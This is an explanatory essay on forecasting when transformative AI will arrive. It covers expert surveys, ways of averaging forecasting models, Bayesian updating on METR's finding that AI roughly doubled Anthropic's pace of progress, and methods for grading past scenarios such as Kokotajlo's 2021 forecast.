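
Uncertainty about how much computation transformative AI requires makes its arrival date very uncertain. Suppose the amount of computation developers can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold every two years. A requirement a million times larger would then delay transformative AI by 12 years, and the full range from 10^24 to 10^52 would span 56 years.

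Cotra's report gave an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2052. In 2022 she moved her median 12 years earlier, to 2040, because she had come to think that AI could be transformative with fewer capabilities and that scaling up existing methods was more likely to be enough. Neither change in her views came from new findings about the brain.

Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, and that expert surveys had also shifted to earlier dates. They consider agreement between independent methods stronger evidence than any single forecast. That is reasonable, but these methods are not fully independent, because the people who answer surveys and trade on markets also read the models' forecasts.

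### Averaging models that disagree

A reader who finds several models partly convincing can give each a weight and average their probabilities. Suppose one model extrapolates fast growth in AI's abilities and gives AGI an 80% chance by some date. Another, based on computing power, gives 35%, and one that relies on the history of other technologies gives 5%. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3:

0.3 × 80% + 0.4 × 35% + 0.3 × 5% = 39.5%

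No single model gives this figure. It reflects the reader's uncertainty about which model to believe.

A scenario can affect this calculation by changing the weight a reader gives the model behind it. A reader might give the fast model a weight of only 0.1 because they can't see how AI would get from writing code to doing research. With the other two models weighted in the same proportion as before, their probability is about 28%. If a scenario shows them a believable route and they raise the weight to 0.3, their probability rises to 40%. However vivid the story is, this increase is justified only if the route is new to them and holds up under criticism.

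Epoch AI's review shows how much a forecast can depend on the weights given to different models. Its staff rated five models, including Cotra's and Davidson's, by how likely each was to be essentially right. One employee's weights, 0.42 for Cotra's model and 0.50 for Davidson's, imply about a 26% chance of transformative AI by 2050. A colleague's weights of 0.83 and 0.08 imply about 41%. The team's published average was 27%, with a median year of 2089.

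The averaging method also matters. Epoch AI used the ordinary average for models but combined the forecasts of individuals and groups by taking the geometric mean of their odds. In the example above, the geometric mean would give 33% instead of 40%. The gap grows much larger when one model is extremely confident. If the third model gave 0.01% instead of 5%, the ordinary average would still be 38%, but the geometric mean would fall to 7%. The geometric mean is a poor choice when a very confident model might be wrong, because that model can almost override the others.

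An average also covers only the models that somebody has built. In Epoch AI's review, judgement-based forecasts had a combined median of 2045, earlier than most of the models predicted. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters were using information that none of the models contained. A reader can reserve some probability for possibilities outside every model, but has to choose how much by judgement as well.

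### What surveys measure

Surveying many experts may not avoid these choices. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Among other questions, they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

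Respondents also estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their answer was 2116. That is 69 years later than their date for every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and had named one they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. That may have made them think harder about the obstacles. Also, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

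Even with the same definition, the answer depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until each would be reached. The first group put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 34 years (roughly 2057), and the second within 17 years (roughly 2040).

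Similar differences appear in the answers about takeoff, which matter more for AI 2027's second half. The median respondent gave about a 50% chance that a particular argument was broadly correct, namely that AI would do nearly all research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median was only 20% for a dramatic acceleration within two years of machines surpassing humans at every task, and 10% for AI becoming vastly better than humans at every profession in those two years. The periods differ, so these answers don't necessarily contradict each other. Still, people could support or dispute a fast takeoff by choosing whether to quote the 50% or the 10%.

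The headline date also depends on how the researchers process the answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that they must fit a curve to each person's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves, so their result is itself a mixture. If one expert were certain of 2030 and another of 2100, the averaged curve would reach 50% in 2030, while the average of their dates would be 2065.

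The answer also depends on who is asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers agreed that AI might improve itself, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Researchers at those companies see new systems first, but they may also have joined because they already expected rapid progress.

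None of these groups is reliable on every question. Todd reports that in December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one such problem about 28 years before that date. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that knowing a field well does not make someone good at forecasting it.

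### The newest forecasts

The most recent large panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercial AI that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

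The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by each date is lower. Multiplying by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

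The panel is also forecasting its own future opinion, which caused trouble in an earlier survey. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what share of the panel would choose each one in 2030. These shares are not probabilities, because someone could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised both its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after titotal and others objected to how it had presented the answers.

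Other groups give much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in the project's open survey for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their forecasts of that year's benchmark scores were about right, but people who choose to take such a survey are likely to take fast progress seriously already.

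| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
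| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Open survey for 2025 (AI Futures Project) | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |

The definitions explain part of the spread. A machine that can do every task must be able to install wiring and perform surgery, whereas the AI in the last row only has to think. But Sarma and colleagues found that even people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

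The LEAP dates may deserve less weight. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's first paper, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which covers many questions besides AGI. In the spring 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to be about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but METR measured one of just over three hours before the survey closed. If the panel underestimated progress over the eight months to the end of the year, it may also be underestimating progress over the next 20 years, although a forecast of coding ability is weak evidence about the other occupations in the panel's definition of AGI.

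### How wide the distribution should be

In early 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines, with substantial probability on both early and late dates. He thinks that asking whether timelines are short or long is the wrong approach. His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that nearly all the experts outside it are wrong, though many of them know things that no single person is well placed to judge.

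Ord's second reason is that the experts' own ranges are already broad, even if their reputations suggest otherwise. His main example is Kokotajlo, whom many regard as a leading believer in short timelines. In early 2026 Kokotajlo published a distribution for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would have arrived by then. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile was 2027, and his 90th percentile was some time after 2050.

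Ord divided the same distribution by US presidential terms. The probability was 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for all later terms. The next term was the most likely, but someone who planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Reporting the median as "four years" would also mislead, because most people would take it to mean between three and five.

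Ord's own distribution was broader, with an 80% range from three to 100 years ahead. Its median was 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He admits that "no idea when it will happen" understates how informative such a distribution is. His gave roughly a one in five chance that this kind of AI would arrive within five years, which is enough to affect decisions about careers and policy.

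Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and his division of probability by presidential term are now out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that the AI in Ord's example would arrive before 2028. Even the low end of that range is higher than the 28% Kokotajlo had given for the whole presidential term, which runs until January 2029.

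The revision is consistent with Ord's argument about width. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution gave arrival by 2027 about a 10% chance, so he could move towards an early date that he had not ruled out. Someone who had turned his median into "2029 to 2031" would have ruled out arrival by 2027.

Ord's first reason is weaker than his second, because much of the disagreement between experts comes from asking them different questions. A mixture of forecasts for AI that replaces remote workers, AI that matches top experts and machines that can do every job will be wider than anyone's uncertainty about one of these events. A reader should therefore choose the event first and combine only forecasts of that event, or ones they can convert to it. Experts also don't all deserve equal weight. If one group has repeatedly expected slower progress than occurred, a reader has grounds to trust its late dates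 less and end up with a narrower distribution than Ord's.

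## How new evidence should move a forecast

Whether a revision as large as Kokotajlo's is reasonable depends on the evidence behind it, and probability theory has a rule for working out how far a forecast should move:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a reader gives 20% to a fast world, in which AI takes over AI research by the end of 2027, and 80% to a slow world, in which it does not. Her odds on the fast world are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Investigators then report that one company's AI progress has doubled in speed. She thinks this report had a 30% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 3% chance in the slow one. The ratio of those chances, called the likelihood ratio, is 10. She multiplies her odds by 10 to get 2.5, or a probability of about 71%.

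Of 1,000 imagined worlds, 200 are fast and 800 are slow. Investigators report a doubling in 60 of the fast worlds and 24 of the slow ones. Of the 84 worlds with such a report, 60 are fast, which is again 71%.

The 3% needs the most scrutiny, because it has to cover every way that investigators could report a doubling in a slow world, including by mistake. For example, the company's newest models might suit the benchmarks unusually well, or the company might have bought more hardware. If investigators would report a doubling in 15% of the slow worlds, that is 120 of the 800. The reader's probability then rises only to 60/180, or 33%, even though neither the report nor her view of the fast world has changed.

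The rule also applies when investigators look and find nothing. With the original numbers, 140 fast worlds and 776 slow ones contain no report of a doubling, so the reader should lower her probability from 20% to about 15%. If she would move to 71% after a report but stay at 20% without one, she will grow more confident in the fast world over time even if the slow one is real.

### What both camps expect

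An observation should raise confidence in a scenario only if its rivals made that observation less probable. The best-known rival to AI 2027 is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so large economic effects from AI would not refute their view. They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

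In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, that it would probably master most existing benchmarks soon, and that it might still fail at mundane tasks. Because both sides hold these views, a new benchmark record or a botched flight booking has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely shift a reader's confidence between AI 2027 and its critics.

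Lifland still expects useful evidence before strong AGI. He worries that people won't update on it, because there may be no single observation that settles the matter.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, help show where such evidence could come from. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

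| Observation | Fast-automation view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|
| AI masters most existing benchmarks | Expected | Expected |
| AI writes most of the code at AI companies | Expected | Expected |
| AI still fails at some everyday tasks | Expected for now | Expected |
| Experts accept open-ended research that AI did by itself | Expected soon | Not expected soon |
| Progress speeds up at several companies without extra computing power | Expected soon | Unlikely soon |
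| AI that has automated AI research quickly masters other fields, with little new data from them | Expected | Unlikely |

The last three rows are the ones a forecaster can learn from. But they cover only what AI can do, and Kapoor and colleagues also hold that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Fully automated AI research would barely test this claim about society. A better test would be how long hospitals, courts and firms take to change once AI has a new ability.

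### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most important evidence so far on the fifth row, though it covers only one company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI.

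The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
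| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case 1.9 probably overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The shape of the increase matters as well as its size. After a single jump in the score, perhaps from training a much larger model, progress would return to its old rate. If AI is speeding up research, the score should keep climbing faster. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos, but he argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule out that explanation.

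dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the chart and found a compromise that also fits: a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. But two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be different versions of them, so they are not fully separate data points. On this reading, AI still speeds up research but explains less of the past year's gains.

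METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress anyway.

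Anthropic made redactions, which it said were meant to keep useful information from other AI developers, so readers have to take much of this on trust. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Investigators are less likely to reach a conclusion through wishful thinking if it contradicts what they believed, so the team's surprise should lower a reader's estimate of how likely this report would be if AI progress were slow.

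Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's result. Mowshowitz therefore made only minor changes to his forecast and thought that people making major ones were correcting an earlier failure to update. Given Anthropic's estimate, the likelihood ratio of METR's report in favor of a fast world is smaller for someone who had already counted that estimate than for someone who had heard nothing.

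### What a doubling would require

For overall progress to double, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

A speed-up in software raises the overall pace of AI progress only in proportion to software's share of past progress, as in AI 2027's calculation. To double the overall pace, software must improve three times as fast if it accounted for half of past progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounted for two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

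Cotra then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of labour when that computing power stays on trend. Improving software two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining the new pace for several months would take even more, because ideas get harder to find. She arrives at an uplift of about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

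Anthropic's employees reported a similar figure in informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji. The reported uplift reached 12 in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) explains that he had largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind, partly because such uplifts have strange consequences. He calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. His figures correspond to a rule in which making researchers seven times faster is worth as much as having 49 times as many, because extra people get in one another's way. A company could then keep one in 49 of its researchers, about 2%, and do as well as it would with all of them but without that AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that trade.

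OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's computing power. On Tadepalli's assumptions, either answer implies that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He thinks the true effect is larger, but not much larger.

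The survey is useful because it asks people for a price, which is harder to inflate than a multiple. But it measures the gain over GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 gave, and it comes from a company other than Anthropic. It lowers the probability that a tenfold uplift is normal at leading AI companies, but is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic has one.

### Keeping the simulations that match

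Lifland and colleagues published their response five days after METR's report. They first had to convert METR's estimates into an AI-driven acceleration, the part of the speed-up that comes from AI. If speed doubles and AI supplies 80% of the increase, adding the contributions gives 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8, while multiplying them gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. They used 1.7, which is five months ahead of AI 2027's pace on this measure, although in February they had graded reality as behind the scenario. Across METR's range, the multiplier method gives values from 1.2 to 2.4.

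Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November 2026 at under 4%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which contained that forecast, said that the team's dates had barely changed and that the team felt somewhat more confident in them.

Lifland and colleagues updated the forecast without changing the model. Each simulation produces a complete history of AI progress, including how much AI speeds up research in each month and when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives. They kept only the minority of histories that matched METR's estimate, and in those the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

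This applies the odds rule to thousands of hypotheses at once. Histories that match the observation keep their weight, and the weight of the rest drops to zero.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates moved later. A single measurement of speed gives little information about how quickly the speed is increasing, and many of the histories that reached 1.7 in November had been below 1.2 in May, so they had risen even faster. When the acceleration rises from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the extra speed from AI grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three months. In a history that stood at 1.05 in May, it would have doubled every month and a half or so. The second condition removes such histories, which would have reached SAR very soon.

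They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Model filtered to match 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
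| Davidson's simple model of software improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift staff report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further automation, which most of the simpler methods leave out. The team concluded that SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, but did not adopt February 2027 as its forecast.

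Six methods mostly point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker support for that year than it looks because they share much of their evidence. Several rely on data from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, automation figures and employees' reports of uplift. If those data exaggerate AI's contribution, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. Davidson's model also assumes that software improvements can keep leading to further improvements without more hardware, which is part of what the two camps dispute.

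Filtering at 1.7 has another problem, because METR's estimate is so uncertain. Suppose the model produces ten simulated histories with an acceleration of 1.2 for every one with 1.7, and METR would be four times as likely to publish its result if the true figure were 1.7 as if it were 1.2. After the report, 1.2 is still 2.5 times as likely as 1.7. A forecaster who trusts the model should therefore expect the true figure to be lower than the measured one, and should give the slower histories some weight instead of discarding them.

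### Where the model went wrong

A forecaster who distrusts the model need not make that correction, and a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is a reason to distrust it. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought that an acceleration of 1.7 had a 20% chance if it was wrong. There was then a 3.6% chance (0.9 × 4%) that the model was right and this result would occur, and a 2% chance (0.1 × 20%) that the model was wrong and it would occur. The forecaster's confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 3.6/5.6, or about 64%. Filtering the simulations doesn't make this adjustment, because it selects the settings that fit the result but doesn't test whether the model's structure is wrong.

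Lifland and colleagues looked at changes to the model's settings and structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates is that AIs that have nearly automated coding help much more than the model allows, even while some coding tasks still need humans. Research could then speed up early without any unusual improvement in the AIs' judgement.

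Which explanation is right affects when SAR arrives. In the median history that survived filtering, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026, so SAR is close. If faster coding explains more of the acceleration, AI's taste may be much worse and SAR further away, even though research today is equally fast.

Some evidence on taste exists, and it mostly supports the later date. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks lasting a few days. But people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. AI also did poorly in two other cases where it had to choose what was worth doing. Reviewers for Kapoor and colleagues rejected the agents' papers, and METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. None of this tests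 Anthropic's unreleased models, and median human researchers have papers rejected too. Outsiders could check the claim about taste directly by having experts compare experiments proposed by AIs and by ordinary researchers without knowing which is which.

Changing a forecasting model's settings in response to one striking result also risks counting that result twice. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models that led Kokotajlo and colleagues to shorten their doubling times in April. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both changes moved the forecast date earlier. Making both is justified if he was impressed by something the horizon measurement had missed, such as how useful the model was in daily work, but it counts the same evidence twice if he was impressed by the coding ability that METR had already measured.

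### More experiments as a rival cause

METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out compute for experiments. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, he estimates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. He argues that such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute. He expects growth in experiment compute to explain roughly as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI uplift does.

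In his argument, AI also contributes indirectly, because its help is the reason to buy the extra computing power. Someone explaining past progress could reasonably credit AI with the effects of both its direct help and the extra computing power, but it is better to separate the two when forecasting. A company can shift hardware from other uses to experiments only until it runs short, whereas better AI can keep speeding up research. Anthropic could largely settle the point by publishing how fast its computing power for experiments has grown.

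Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found an earlier acceleration and traced it to another cause, reasoning models. These models already existed during much of METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone doesn't explain a further doubling well. But the episode shows that a new training method can speed up progress for a while without AI doing much of the research, so forecasters should give high readings a fair probability even in the slow world.

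Tadepalli's broader objection concerns what happens after SAR. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research but expect it to need data from other fields before it can match experts there. METR's evidence doesn't address that later step. Suppose a reader raises her probability of SAR in 2027 from 20% to 71%, and gives a 40% chance that AI matching all top experts would quickly follow. The 40% should stay the same, so her probability for the whole sequence rises from 8% to 28%.

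### A steady line at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, a month before METR's report, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). The news site Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

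The two findings are compatible, because DeepMind's internal AI may have been weaker than Anthropic's and so helped its researchers less. But Google's newest models have closed much of the gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's public models, and Tadepalli has seen no good explanation of how DeepMind did this with weaker AI helping its researchers. He takes this as evidence that AI uplift does not yet decide which company leads.

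The reader from the earlier example can also update on DeepMind's report. Suppose it had a 40% chance of appearing in the fast world, where one company could be far ahead of the others, and an 80% chance in the slow world, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If METR's report had raised her estimate to 71%, DeepMind's should lower it to 56%. If METR's had raised it only to 33%, DeepMind's should return it to 20%, where she began. These numbers are invented. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and anyone who changed their forecast after METR's report but ignored DeepMind's has in effect given DeepMind's a likelihood ratio of 1.

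In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Self-improvement in that broad sense could be a major factor even while progress stays on trend, for instance if it offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI's help may also have grown since the October report.

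An executive's remark deserves less weight than a measurement, because executives have reasons to praise their company's technology whether progress is fast or slow. A company may also have reason to understate acceleration in its safety reports, since finding that AI has sharply accelerated research can bring awkward obligations. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company told investors only that it "may imminently" do so. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

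### What would separate the forecasts next

Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability, and recommend combining several imperfect signals. Combining signals helps most when they can go wrong for different reasons. Another index built from benchmarks would share many of the weaknesses of METR's main measurement. It would add more if outsiders used METR's method to assess OpenAI or DeepMind, because that could show whether Anthropic is an exception.

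Records of AI at work have different weaknesses. Naam calculates that METR's trend implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best AI in September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Such a short horizon is more likely if AI progress is slow, but perhaps only slightly. People may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, and some of the tasks may be impossible, which would keep the measured horizon short even if progress were fast.

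Forecasters disagree about how far to move their estimates while they wait for better measurements. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's revision but gives SAR in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had slowed development.

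The filtered model can be tested much sooner. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to that model, which puts the chance of SAR by the end of February 2027 at 50%, and to a slower model, which puts it at 5%. If March begins without SAR, and no company or government has deliberately slowed development, the weight on the filtered model should fall from 50% to about 34%. If SAR has arrived by then, that weight should rise to 91%.

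## How scenarios are graded against what happened

A forecast that gives SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the end of February 2027 is easy to score, because it states a probability. Forecasters mostly use two formulas for this. If *p* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

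Lower is better on both, and forecasters average their scores over many events.

| Probability given to an event | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Under either formula, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.30. The formulas differ mainly in the penalty for misplaced certainty. Someone who gives 100% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1 but an infinite logarithmic score.

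A story gives probabilities for very few of its claims. No scenario writer claims to be 100% certain of every sentence, and grading the story as if they were would make the logarithmic score infinite after a single mistake. The claims also depend on one another. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, the surge of AI propaganda, the filter bubbles and the divided internet would count as three errors, though they are largely the same mistake.

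Grading forecasts with stated probabilities also takes judgement. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra picked an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI an 80% chance of doing each easier task and a 20% chance of doing each harder one by the end of the year. When she checked them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had beaten a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a passable visual novel, but it was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

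The harder mathematics task was to write a paper that a top journal could publish. AI had by then proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures, but several people told Cotra that it could not explain the results well enough for a journal. If the year had ended then, her ten forecasts would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.22 with the paper counted as done and 0.16 with it counted as not done. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, so much of her apparent skill depends on one debatable verdict.

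### Thirty-five claims from 2021

Graders usually start by breaking a scenario into claims. The most detailed grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), which covers the chapters for 2022 to 2024. It lists everything that could reasonably count as a prediction and scores each one 2 if clearly right, 1 if ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if clearly wrong.

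| Verdict | Chapter for 2022 | Chapter for 2023 | Chapter for 2024 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All claims | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

A little over half of the claims were fully correct, whether or not one uses the evaluation's printed totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong. That share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each chapter builds on the one before.

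Whether "over half" is impressive depends on what the claims were. If Kokotajlo had been certain of all 35 claims, his average Brier score would be 0.20 with the partly right ones counted as right and 0.46 with them counted as wrong. The first is better than the 0.25 he would get by giving every claim a 50% probability, and the second is much worse. Neither is his actual score, because he was not certain of them.

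The evaluator also has to choose which statements to list as predictions and how to divide them. "The hype is building" counts as one prediction. A sentence about the largest models of 2023 gives their size, cost, training time and share of Nvidia's chips, which a grader could count as one prediction or four. When the evaluator asked an AI model, o3-mini, to make its own list, it missed several predictions but found two that he had overlooked. Its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale, though only he could search the web.

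The evaluator also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, to avoid giving full credit for easy ones. A rating of 1 meant the prediction was already common knowledge, 2 that it was the expert consensus, 3 that it was speculative but on trend, 4 that it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 that there was no trend to go on. He multiplied correctness by difficulty, a method the research group Arb had used on famous futurists. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Isaac Asimov 2.50. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and the evaluator called the comparison somewhat unfair.

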